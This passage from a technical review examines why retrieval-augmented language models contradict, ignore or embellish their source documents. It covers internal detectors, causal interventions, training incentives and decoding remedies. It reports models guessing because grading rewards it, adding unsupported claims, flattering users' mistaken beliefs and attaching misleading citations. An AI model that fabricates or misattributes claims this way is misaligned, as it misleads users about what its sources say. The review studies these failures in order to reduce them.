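Here x_{l−1} is the sum after the previous layer, a_l is the contribution of layer l's attention heads, and m_l is the contribution of its feed-forward part. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for every possible next token.

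An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and brings in information from the tokens with the highest weights. Some heads, called copying heads, mostly raise the scores of the tokens they attend to. If such a head attends to "17:00" in the notice, "17:00" becomes more likely in the answer.

A feed-forward layer has no direct access to other tokens. It compares the running sum with patterns stored in its parameters and adds the information associated with any that match, so it could contribute "18:00" without any document. Researchers generally regard these layers as the main store of parametric knowledge, though they also have other functions.

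Applying the final conversion to the sum at an earlier layer gives a rough estimate of what the model would write if it stopped there. This method is called the logit lens. Comparing the estimates before and after a component's contribution shows how that component changed the prediction.

### A score for the context and a score for memory

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) used these parts to measure how strongly a model relies on each source. It mainly studied Llama 2 7B and the model's hand-labelled answers in RAGTruth.

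The external context score is calculated separately for each attention head. For each token of the answer, the method finds the 10% of context tokens to which the head gives the most weight. It averages these tokens' last-layer vectors, then measures how similar the average is to the vector for the answer token. The score is low if the head attends to the wrong part of the context, or if it attends to the right part but the information doesn't reach the answer.

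Their parametric knowledge score covers one feed-forward layer at a time. The logit lens gives the next-token probabilities before the layer's contribution (P) and after it (Q), and the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is zero if the layer changed nothing, and it can't exceed one bit.

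Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score in faithful answers than in hallucinated ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, though the correlation was moderate (0.41). The later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores in hallucinated answers. The detector, also called ReDeEP, combines the heads and layers that are most closely related to hallucination:

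H = α · (sum of knowledge scores) − β · (sum of context scores)

The weights α and β are positive and come from a regression on labelled answers. A higher H means a higher predicted risk of hallucination.

The name "parametric knowledge score" is somewhat misleading, because the score measures how much a layer changes the prediction, regardless of the source of the change. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2 1.5B was given a document saying that mosquitoes have "a pair of wings" and answered that a mosquito has two. Feed-forward layers near the end of the network sharply raised the probability of "two". That change would count towards the score, even though the document supports the answer.

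### Detectors built on sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, so a person can often describe what a feature responds to.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses such features in a detector called RAGLens. The researchers run a finished answer through the model together with its question and documents, and record each feature's highest value across all tokens. They then rank the features by mutual information, which is how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about whether people labelled the answer as hallucinated. The detector keeps the top 1,000 features, learns a separate curve for each, and adds up the curves' outputs.

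In Llama 3.1 8B, feature 22790 becomes active before unsupported numbers and dates, for instance on the phrase "at the age of" when the source gives no age. Feature 17721 is active on words that the source supports, and it lowers the predicted risk.

The table compares four detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. SEP is a simpler classifier that uses the model's internal numbers directly, and RAGAS prompts a language model to check the answer. Dolly is a second dataset, whose creators checked that each document was relevant and accurate.

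| Detector | RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | Dolly, Llama 2 7B | Dolly, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.896 | 0.876 | 0.857 |
| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.842 |
| SEP | 0.714 | 0.810 | 0.607 | 0.709 |
| RAGAS | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.665 | 0.641 |

RAGLens had the highest AUC of the 17 detectors in all four columns of Xiong and colleagues' table. However, its performance depends heavily on the training data. A version trained on RAGTruth scored 0.80 on AggreFact, a set of summaries by older models, but a version trained on AggreFact scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth. The features must therefore partly capture errors typical of one dataset.

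A large judge model may still do better. On RAGTruth's summaries, RAGLens with Llama 2 7B had a balanced accuracy of 69.7%, while GPT-4o reached 82.6% in tests by Tamber and colleagues. However, the two tests may not cover the same answers.

The features were most informative around the middle layers for summaries and answers to questions, but the layer made little difference for overviews of businesses. This is compatible with the later layers that Sun and colleagues identified, because an error can arise in a different layer from the one where a detector works best.

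Hu and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation to trace each part of an answer back through the network. The method divides the credit for each output token among the earlier tokens, keeping the total constant from layer to layer. Hallucinated passages drew more on the model's own preceding text and less on the documents. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model generates factual claims the way it generates connecting text, which depends mostly on the words just before it. Position could explain part of the pattern, because additions in RAGTruth tend to come late in an answer, when there is more of the model's own text to draw on.

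### Removing one sentence at a time

Li and colleagues measure how much an answer depends on each sentence in the context. They keep the answer fixed, delete one sentence, and compare the probabilities at every token of the answer:

JSD(c_i) = Σ_j JSD( P(r_j | C, Q) ‖ P(r_j | C without c_i, Q) )

Here c_i is the deleted sentence, r_j is the j-th token of the answer, C is the context and Q is the question. The answer depends most on the sentence with the highest total.

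In the earlier example with made-up scores, a notice that adds five points to the score for 17:00 raises that answer's probability from about 5% to 88%, so deleting the notice gives a divergence of about 0.60 bits. If the notice adds only two points, the probability rises to 27% and 18:00 remains the most likely answer, but the divergence is still about 0.07 bits. The measure can therefore distinguish a notice that had no effect from one whose effect was too small to change the answer. Li and colleagues suggest flagging an answer if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, because the model has probably answered from memory or received irrelevant passages.

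On MuSiQue, whose contexts averaged 94 sentences, the method was about 10.7% more accurate on average than the alternatives at identifying the labelled supporting sentence. It can miss evidence that appears more than once, because deleting one copy leaves the other. In one example, the question was when a member of the band Ratata was born. The sentence with Mauro Scocco's birth date scored 18.64, while the sentence identifying him as the band's singer scored only 0.11, although the question can't be answered without that link. His name and the band's also appear together elsewhere in the context.

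In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) describes a detector that measures how much the documents raise the average log-probability of each sentence in the answer. It flags a sentence as unsupported if the documents make little difference. Context-aware decoding uses the same contrast to steer the answer.

On RAGTruth, the method's AUC ranged from 0.717 to 0.745 across six scoring models. A judge model was more accurate but needed about 47 times as much computation as the smallest scoring model. The method did worst on short answers to factual questions, which the scoring model can often produce from memory.

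None of the six models wrote the answers it scored. An operator could therefore use this method to check a closed model's answers, but the results would show how the documents affect the scoring model, not the model that wrote the answers.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Deleting a sentence shows that the answer depends on it, but not which parts of the model are responsible. The detectors don't show this either, since a signal that predicts hallucination may be a side effect of it. Researchers can test whether a component causes hallucination by changing it and observing what the model then writes.

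Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise. Separately, they multiplied the output of the five feed-forward layers most closely related to hallucination by ten. As a control, they did the same to neighbouring heads and layers. The model's prediction loss on the text of faithful answers was significantly larger when they altered the chosen components than when they altered the controls.

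Sun and colleagues conclude that these components cause hallucinations, but their experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that the model needs them to work normally to produce faithful text. They didn't count hallucinations, and running a layer at ten times its usual strength could damage any kind of output.

Their second intervention is closer to a direct test. Whenever the risk score H passes a threshold, the system strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward layers before choosing the next token. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the resulting answers with the originals, and report that hallucinations fell "to a certain extent". Because the system changes both kinds of component at once, their effects can't be separated in this result.

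Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) give stronger causal evidence in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They asked each model for capitals it could correctly name from memory, but added a false context, such as "The capital of France is Rome". They then switched off parts of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. The early feed-forward layers had a large effect on the probability of the answer, while the late ones had little or no effect. In the middle and late layers, attention mattered most at the last position, where the model produces its answer.

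Next, they blocked the last position from attending to particular words. When the model would answer "Paris", blocking "Rome" made Paris more likely, while blocking "France" in the false context made it less likely. The subject's name in a document therefore helps bring up the remembered answer. In the same way, a notice that names the museum might make both the old and the new closing times more likely.

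Some of the attention heads in the later layers mostly brought in the answer the model remembered, and others mostly brought in the answer from the context. Jin and colleagues call these memory heads and context heads. Across eight models, removing memory heads raised the average rate of following the context from 50.3% to 88.8%, and removing context heads raised the average rate of following memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. The contexts in these tests were false and the answers were very short, but Jin and colleagues report that the method also made models more faithful to passages retrieved for ordinary questions.

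The small effect of late feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL is hard to reconcile with the importance Sun and colleagues give them. The tasks may explain the difference, because naming a capital takes only a word or two, while RAGTruth's answers run to many sentences in which the model can add information from memory.

Li and colleagues weakened the five components (attention heads and feed-forward layers) that depended most on the key sentence, each by up to 30%, when they pushed the prediction away from the response. In Qwen2 7B, the rate of answers that contradicted the correct answer in the key sentence fell from 13.4% to 8.2%. Weakening five random components lowered it only to 12.7% and made the answers less accurate. The result is tentative because the paper describes a sample of only 200 questions. The rates may be averages over several runs, since 13.4% of 200 is not a whole number.

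A feature that predicts an error may not cause it, so prediction and cause need separate tests. The feature for unsupported numbers in RAGLens becomes active before invented ages, but suppressing it did not prevent them when Xiong and colleagues tested it with a source that gave no age. After the words "age of", the model wrote "25" with the feature set to zero, "30" with a strongly negative value, and "an unspecified age" with a large positive value. The feature therefore seems to work more like a warning than a cause of the error. This evidence consists of a few worked examples, and some other features become active only after the unsupported word has appeared, which is too late to prevent it.

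The models in these studies have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, except for Qwen3-Next-80B, on which Li and colleagues tested only the deletion of sentences. Only the developer of a closed frontier model could repeat the internal measurements on it, because they require the model's weights. Xiong and colleagues found that detectors built on larger models generally worked better, so the signals may well exist in frontier models too. It's less clear that the same heads and layers would be responsible for them.

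### Does the model have the right answer when it departs from it?

The right answer is in the model's input, but it may not reach the part of the computation that produces the reply. Sun and colleagues examined hallucinated answers from Llama 2 7B. They split each document into passages and found the one that received the most attention while the model generated the unsupported words. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the model's attention heads had attended to the right information. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model usually attends to the right information but then fails to retain it.

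The 77.5% may be too high because the test was fairly lenient. GPT-4o received the human annotator's explanation of the error and had to decide whether the passage could support the claim that a conflict existed. A head can also attend to the right passage without picking out the right fact. In the museum's notice, for example, "17:00" and "16:30" are only a few words apart.

The experiments that remove memory heads are better evidence that the right answer was available. Removing a head adds no information about the document, so if the model then answers "Rome", the other heads must have been able to supply that answer, and memory had outweighed it. The answer was available in the sense that changing a few components would produce it. This doesn't mean the model had identified the answer as correct and then written something else.

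Xiong and colleagues claim more broadly that models "know more than they tell". When the researchers asked Llama 2 7B to reason step by step about whether RAGTruth answers were faithful, its judgments were no better than chance (AUC 0.48). A detector that used the same model's features scored 0.88, but it was trained on thousands of human labels, which the model's own judgments did not use. The detector was also applied to finished answers, many of them written by other models, and recognising an unsupported claim when both the claim and the document are in view is easier than avoiding it while writing.

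When a model embellishes, the source may contain no correct detail to copy. If the source gives no age, for example, strengthening the copying heads can't supply one, and the model has to leave the age out. The warning feature could help because it becomes active before the model writes the number.

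## Theories of why having the answer does not stop confabulation

Measurements inside a model can show that memory outweighed the document in a particular answer, but not why training produced a model that does this. Four possible explanations concern how developers grade models, which answers preference training rewards, what training text leaves out, and how well models read. More than one can be true, and each predicts a different pattern of errors.

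### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess in exams. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, so a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining.

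They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so a model that is 60% sure expects to lose three points by answering and does better to abstain. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the paper he co-wrote, blames post-training that scores "I don't know" like an error for destroying calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

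Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but their result applies to all language models, including those that use retrieval. Ordinary grading still rewards guessing "whenever search fails to yield a confident answer". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that search can't bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

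The theory predicts that models will guess when the context is insufficient, and they often do. Joren and colleagues found that adding documents made models abstain less. Of the 39 models tested by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 35 answered without the key information at a much higher rate than they declined to answer when they had it. The researchers suspect the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and counts every abstention as a mistake.

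They also tested whether rewards could produce this behaviour by training three small models on different mixtures of questions with sufficient and insufficient context. With sufficient context, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention -1. With insufficient context, abstaining scored 1 and answering -1. When every training question had sufficient context, both Llama models learned to answer 100% of the time, even when the text lacked the answer. When no training question had sufficient context, the models mostly abstained, even if the answer was in the text. Rewards can therefore teach a model to guess, although this scheme penalised abstention more heavily than ordinary benchmarks do.

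OLMo 3 7B, a model in the same tests, fits the theory poorly. Its training included reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which should have encouraged guessing. Yet it declined 48.4% of questions whose answer was in the text, and answered only 12.2% of those whose answer was missing.

### When the answer is on the page

Kalai and colleagues' rule compares answering with abstaining, but it doesn't favour one answer over another. Suppose the museum's notice is in the prompt. The model gives 17:00 a probability d of being right and the remembered 18:00 a probability m, and a wrong answer costs k points. The expected scores are

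17:00: d − k(1 − d)

18:00: m − k(1 − m)

Copying the notice has a higher expected score than answering from memory by (d − m)(1 + k), which is positive whenever the model considers the notice more likely to be right than its memory (d > m). This holds at any penalty k, including the zero penalty of ordinary grading. The incentive to guess therefore can't explain why the model answers 18:00.

A defender of the theory could reply that the model may be uncertain whether the notice settles the question, since the notice might be out of date or belong to another museum with a similar name. Suppose these doubts leave the remembered time, 18:00, with a probability of 45% and the notice's time, 17:00, with 35%. Under ordinary grading, 18:00 is the best answer, but with a nine-point penalty for wrong answers, both times have negative expected scores and the model should abstain. Grading can therefore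 lead an uncertain model to contradict the document, but only if the model already gives its remembered answer a higher probability than the document's, which grading does not explain.

There is some evidence of such doubt. Averaged over the four parts of the benchmark by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B declined 7.7% of questions whose answer was in the text, and Qwen3.6 27B declined 6.4% without its thinking mode. Qwen3 8B declined 13.9% with the original documents and 45.8% with versions that contradicted the facts, so a conflict with memory seems to make it more hesitant. However, in these cases the models abstained instead of guessing. Training copies of a model with different penalties for wrong answers would be a better test. If doubt combined with grading causes the contradictions, a higher penalty should turn many of them into abstentions.

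Kalai and colleagues also have a theory of errors from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They show that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at telling valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

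This result is much weaker when the answer is in the prompt. The museum's closing time is as arbitrary as a birthday, but if the prompt includes the notice, one line of it is enough to determine whether "17:00" is valid. The theory then predicts few errors unless the model has poor reading comprehension.

The theory also does not explain embellishment. If a grader checks only the closing time, "17:00, and free on Sundays" scores the same as "17:00". For open-ended replies, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood. Under that rule, an unsupported addition can only lower the expected score.

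### Preference training and added claims

Developers also train models on comparisons, in which a person or a judge model sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Often, a reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score r, typically by fitting

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Further training then adjusts the language model to write higher-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

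The explanation for embellishment is that raters like full, fluent answers and seldom check every claim against the documents. Suppose an extra sentence adds v points of reward by looking helpful, but the answer loses c points if the rater notices that the documents don't support it, which happens with probability q. Adding the sentence then raises the expected reward whenever v is greater than q × c. A rater who has only skimmed the museum's notice may well prefer the answer that mentions free Sundays. This gives the model a reason to go beyond a correct passage, which ordinary grading does not. If this explanation is right, unsupported additions will increase after preference training, mostly in open-ended replies and where checking is hardest.

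WildBench, one of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, uses a judge model to rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. They note that its instructions may give "I don't know" a lower score than a "fair" response containing hallucinations. Such scoring could encourage confabulation, but this example concerns abstention rather than additions to a supported answer.

More direct evidence comes from tests of reward models. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected 1,485 pairs of answers to questions with retrieved documents. Four commercial models judged which answer in each pair was better, and their ratings correlated well with people's (0.84). *RAG-RewardBench* then compared these judgments with those of 45 reward models, some of them general language models acting as judges, to see how often they preferred the same answer, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

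| Reward model | General helpfulness | Citations | Abstention | Conflicting documents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 85.9 | 68.1 | 74.2 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 80.5 | 62.9 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 64.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 78.6 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 65.8 | 65.3 |

The abstention column covers questions whose answers were not in the documents. The Tülu 3 reward model scored the worse response higher on about a third of these questions, so training on its scores would sometimes reward fabrication. But all four models scored the better response higher more often than not, so on average their scores favoured appropriate abstention. No column measures unsupported additions separately, and the errors could be random rather than reflect a bias toward fuller answers. These reward models date from 2024 or earlier.

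*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) is better evidence that raters can prefer style to accuracy. It found that people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over a correct one. But it studied users' beliefs rather than retrieved documents.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, show that preference training can make models less faithful to a document. They wrote two versions of 940 documents, differing only in whether the main claim agreed or conflicted with the models' knowledge, and had models summarise both. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The table gives the faithfulness rate on agreeing documents minus the rate on conflicting ones, in percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage before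 DPO, trains a model on example answers.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

For conflicting documents about safety-related topics, the share of Tülu 3 70B's summaries that reversed the claim without warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The researchers suggest that the preference data mark faithful summaries of false or harmful claims as the worse answer. To test this, they rebuilt the pairs to prefer the faithful summary and repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7, which is good evidence that the choice of preferred answers matters. Supervised fine-tuning also contributes, since it alone produced 9.7 points of the final 21.8-point gap in their own training run.

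Zahraei and colleagues also scored faithful and unfaithful answers with the Tülu 3 reward model, which gave the faithful answer a higher score in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety topics. The reward model therefore doesn't reward unfaithfulness in general, but it favors faithful answers less where language models misreport documents most. On factual content, the researchers describe a reward signal that works against faithfulness, but pairing the answers a second way gave conflicting results.

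All of this evidence concerns models contradicting claims, mostly false ones. When documents agreed with what the models knew, the models were almost always faithful, but the test checked only how they treated the main claim, so a summary could add an invented detail and still pass. Researchers could test embellishment directly by adding one fluent, unsupported sentence to a faithful answer and checking whether the reward rises. They could also give the same model correct documents before and after preference training and count its additions.

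Some evidence counts against the theory that preference training causes embellishment. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which preference training reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions, although that work concerns factual accuracy rather than faithfulness. The newest models tested on RAGTruth's inputs also made far fewer unsupported claims than the 2023 models, even though developers now do a lot of preference training. The theory remains plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial.

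### No record of where a statement came from

In pretraining, a model minimises

−Σ log p(y_i | y_<i)

where y_i is the next token and y_<i is the text before it. The loss falls whenever the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. It makes no difference whether the evidence for that token was in the preceding text or in a thousand other texts that the model has learned from, and nothing in the formula labels the source.

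Ordinary writing mixes facts from a source with the writer's background knowledge. An article might announce a museum's new hours and continue, "The museum, which opened in 1905, ...". The year comes from the journalist's background knowledge, and training rewards the model for predicting it. Maynez and colleagues found that, by their strict standard, even most summaries written by journalists contained something the articles didn't support. A model that learned from such text would tend to follow a faithful sentence with a plausible detail from memory, and it can do this even when the detail contradicts the document.

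Joren and colleagues give an example in which it is useful for a model to mix the retrieved context with its own knowledge. A question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes it as a video game and says that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but the model must infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. The answer, "Walt Disney", does not show which part came from the context and which from the model. A wrong inference of the same kind could produce a confident error.

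If this explanation is right, models will use memory even when told not to, and their citations will not reliably show where claims came from. Both predictions match earlier results. In tests by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, models answered from memory despite being told not to. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, the largest models usually attached citations to claims from memory. However, a model could also attach such citations if it had kept track of where the claims came from and training had rewarded it for citing something anyway.

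Models seem to distinguish, to some extent, between what a document claims and what they learned in training. When Zahraei and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarising, 65.1% of the reasoning traces they classified contained an argument that the document was misinformation, followed by a decision not to report its claim. In Gemma 3 27B, the difference in internal activity between versions of a document that agreed with the model's training and versions that conflicted with it lay almost entirely along one direction. Removing the component along that direction made 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries faithful.

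A model has some means of telling its document from its memory. However, the pretraining objective never requires it to keep the two separate or to write only what the document supports. This follows from the objective's formula, but how much unfaithfulness the lack of this requirement causes is unknown. Researchers could find out by training one model on text that marks the origin of each statement and another on the same text without the marks.

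### Misreading and failing to combine facts

The remaining explanation is that the model tries to use the document and gets it wrong. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The correct answer is one, and the question contains everything needed to find it. The researchers attribute the error to a poor model for the task, since DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the letters and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that search may not help with errors of this kind.

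If misreading is responsible, errors should increase with the number of facts a question requires and decrease as models get better. The results from Zhang, Peng and colleagues fit this. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers when the original text contained the answer, calculated by subtracting the published rates of correct answers and abstentions from 100.

| Model | One passage needed | Several facts needed |
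|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.2 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, thinking | 3.9 | 13.0 |

The two columns use different questions, and the passages for the second were longer, so the number of facts isn't the only difference. But the passages were real, and nobody had edited them to contradict the models' knowledge, so they are closer to ordinary use than those in most experiments on conflicts. The earlier tests with invented variables also show models failing to combine facts where memory can't help.

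However, misreading can't explain the results on conflicting documents. Zahraei and colleagues used the same template for both versions, so both should be equally easy to read, yet models were nearly always faithful to one and much less faithful to the other. This gap in faithfulness was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 points for the larger 70B version. Asking the 70B model to reason first widened the gap to 40.7 points, although reasoning should help a model that has misread the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 45.4 points even when the task was to reproduce the document's conclusion almost word for word.

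Misreading also does little to explain why models add claims that are not in the documents. A model that gives the café's hours as the museum's has misread the notice, but misreading doesn't explain a claim about Sunday admission, which the notice never mentions.

### How the explanations compare

The table matches each explanation to the three kinds of unfaithfulness and gives a result that would count against it.

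| Explanation | Contradicting | Ignoring | Embellishing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading rewards guessing | Only if the model already rates its memory above the document | Yes, when the context is insufficient or the model doubts that it settles the question | No, because an extra claim earns nothing | Models guess just as often after training that penalises wrong answers more than abstentions |
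| Preference training rewards full, fluent answers | Yes, where the preference data mark faithful reports as worse | Possibly, if an answer from memory looks equally good to a rater | Yes, but without direct evidence so far | A model makes as many unsupported additions before preference training as after it |
| Training doesn't mark sources | Yes, when memory outweighs the document | Yes, because memory alone can supply the answer | Yes, because ordinary writing adds background knowledge | Training on text that marks the source of every statement makes no difference |
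| The model misreads or can't combine the text | Yes, especially in long or multi-step tasks | Partly, if the model misses the answer and falls back on memory | Poorly, because the added claim has no counterpart in the text | The same errors persist with short, simple documents that the model can copy and explain correctly |

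## Trials of methods that make models keep to their documents

Reducing the influence of a model's memory should make its answers more faithful if the model contradicts documents because memory outweighs them, but should help much less if the model misreads the text. Trials of remedies therefore also test these explanations, though only roughly, because most remedies change several things at once. Most trials use documents that researchers edited to be false, so the few results with unedited documents matter most for judging what a remedy does when the documents are correct.

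### Changing the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to answer only from its documents. Zhang, Peng and colleagues gave all 39 of their models this instruction. On one set of questions whose documents lacked the key information, the models still answered between 8.5% and 81.8% of the questions, depending on the model. The test can't show how much the instruction helped, because no model was tested without it, but the instruction clearly isn't enough by itself.

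*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes presenting the passage as a narrator's statement and asking for the narrator's opinion. For the museum, the prompt might be "The curator writes that the museum now closes at 17:00. According to the curator, when does the museum close?" The question is now about what the curator thinks, so the model can't answer it from memory alone. *Know Or Not* (2025) uses a version that also tells the model to add nothing beyond the stated opinions and to say it doesn't know if none of them is relevant.

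Zhang, Xiang and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, using MuSiQue passages edited to be false. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage of all questions. An over-confidence error is a wrong answer that the passage didn't change, and an incorrect match is a new wrong answer that appears in the passage.

| Prompt | Over-confidence | Incorrect match | Other | All errors |
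|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.6 | 5.2 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Asks for the narrator's opinion | 8.1 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 29.6 |
| Asks for the answer according to the text | 9.8 | 4.9 | 22.4 | 37.1 |
| Assigns the model a role | 3.1 | 18.3 | 49.3 | 70.7 |

The opinion prompt reduced over-confidence errors by 5.5 points, but total errors fell by only 2.5 points because other errors increased. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues conclude that suppressing memory makes models misinterpret the context more often. The prompt may instead have exposed misreading that was already there. Answers from memory don't show whether a model can read the passage correctly, and it may pick the wrong name once it starts using the passage. Either explanation suggests that the errors have two causes and that the prompt addresses only one.

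With the role-playing prompt, the model made the fewest over-confidence errors but by far the most errors overall, because it often refused to answer.

Prompts also work differently on different models, so a prompt that helped an operator's old model may not help its replacement. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combined an opinion prompt with an explicit instruction and tested the combination on passages containing false facts. The share of answers that followed the passage rose from 24.0% to 58.0% for Qwen2 7B, but fell from 35.8% to 32.7% for Llama 3 8B.

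### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, leave the model's parameters alone and change how it chooses each token. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice at every step, once with the documents and once without. It then multiplies the probability with the documents by a factor that shows how much they raised it:

new probability ∝ p(with) × [ p(with) / p(without) ]^a

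The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the results have to be rescaled to add up to one. In terms of the scores the model gives each token before the softmax, this becomes

new score = (1 + a) × score with context − a × score without context

Setting a to zero gives ordinary decoding, and raising it reduces the influence of the model's memory. Shi and colleagues set a to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for documents that contradict the model's memory.

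Suppose that the museum's notice has lowered the score of 18:00 and raised that of 17:00, but not by enough to change the answer. With a = 0.5, the new scores are:

| Answer | With notice | Without notice | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 (remembered) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
| 17:00 (in the notice) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 2.25 |

The answer changes from 18:00 to 17:00. If these are the only candidates and the temperature is 1, the probability of 17:00 rises from about 38% to 68%. Any value of a above 0.2 would make 17:00 the more likely answer.

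If the notice has a misprint and the museum actually closes at 18:00, the numbers in the table stay the same. Ordinary decoding then gives the right time, and context-aware decoding gives the misprinted one. The formula does not depend on whether the document is true, so the method amplifies a false document as much as a correct one.

The method can cause an error even when the document and the model's memory are both right. If the model has already learned the new closing time, 17:00 might score 4.0 with the notice and 3.5 without it. The notice also mentions the café's closing time, which raises 16:30 from 0 to 3.0. With a = 0.5, the formula gives 4.25 for 17:00 and 4.5 for 16:30, so the model gives the visitor the café's closing time. The formula adds most to the answers whose scores the document raised most, and the document can only slightly raise the score of a fact the model had already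 learned.

The method helped most with models that had been using their documents least. It raised LLaMA 30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7% on Natural Questions passages with swapped answers, and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the unedited passages. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained to follow instructions, gained much less on the swapped passages (73.0% to 77.1%) and got worse on the unedited ones (85.5% to 82.5%). Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5's earlier training on Natural Questions.

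Like the results of removing memory heads, these gains are good evidence that a model's memory can override a document, because the method gives the model no new information or training. For the OPT models, the gain on swapped passages grew with model size, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that larger models rely more on their memory.

Context-aware decoding can also remove unsupported details. One news article reported the death of the Irish actor Lally. The summary produced by ordinary decoding called him a "Westminister actor" who had died "aged 82", neither of which was in the article. The summary produced by context-aware decoding described him as best known for *Glenroe* and *Ballykissangel*, both of which the article names. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, LLaMA 30B's score on an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 47.7 to 66.4. The models tested are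 from 2023 or earlier, and most had no instruction training, so current models probably have less to gain.

### The same methods with correct documents

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues also tested the remedies on unedited passages from MuSiQue and SQuAD, and on RealtimeQA. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MuSiQue | SQuAD | RealtimeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 95.2 | 67.3 |
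| Opinion prompt | 83.0 | 96.0 | 75.2 |
| "According to the text" prompt | 80.4 | 94.2 | 76.9 |
| Role-playing prompt | 38.3 | 81.4 | 48.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 81.9 | 91.1 | 61.9 |
| COIECD | 83.3 | 95.1 | 62.8 |
| FaithfulRAG | 85.3 | 96.6 | 81.4 |

Context-aware decoding lowered accuracy in all three columns, so FLAN-T5's familiarity with Natural Questions may not fully explain its loss of accuracy in the earlier trial. The café example suggests a more general reason, which is consistent with the errors on the edited MuSiQue passages. On those passages, context-aware decoding cut over-confidence errors from 13.6% to 8.8% but raised incorrect matches from 5.2% to 10.8%.

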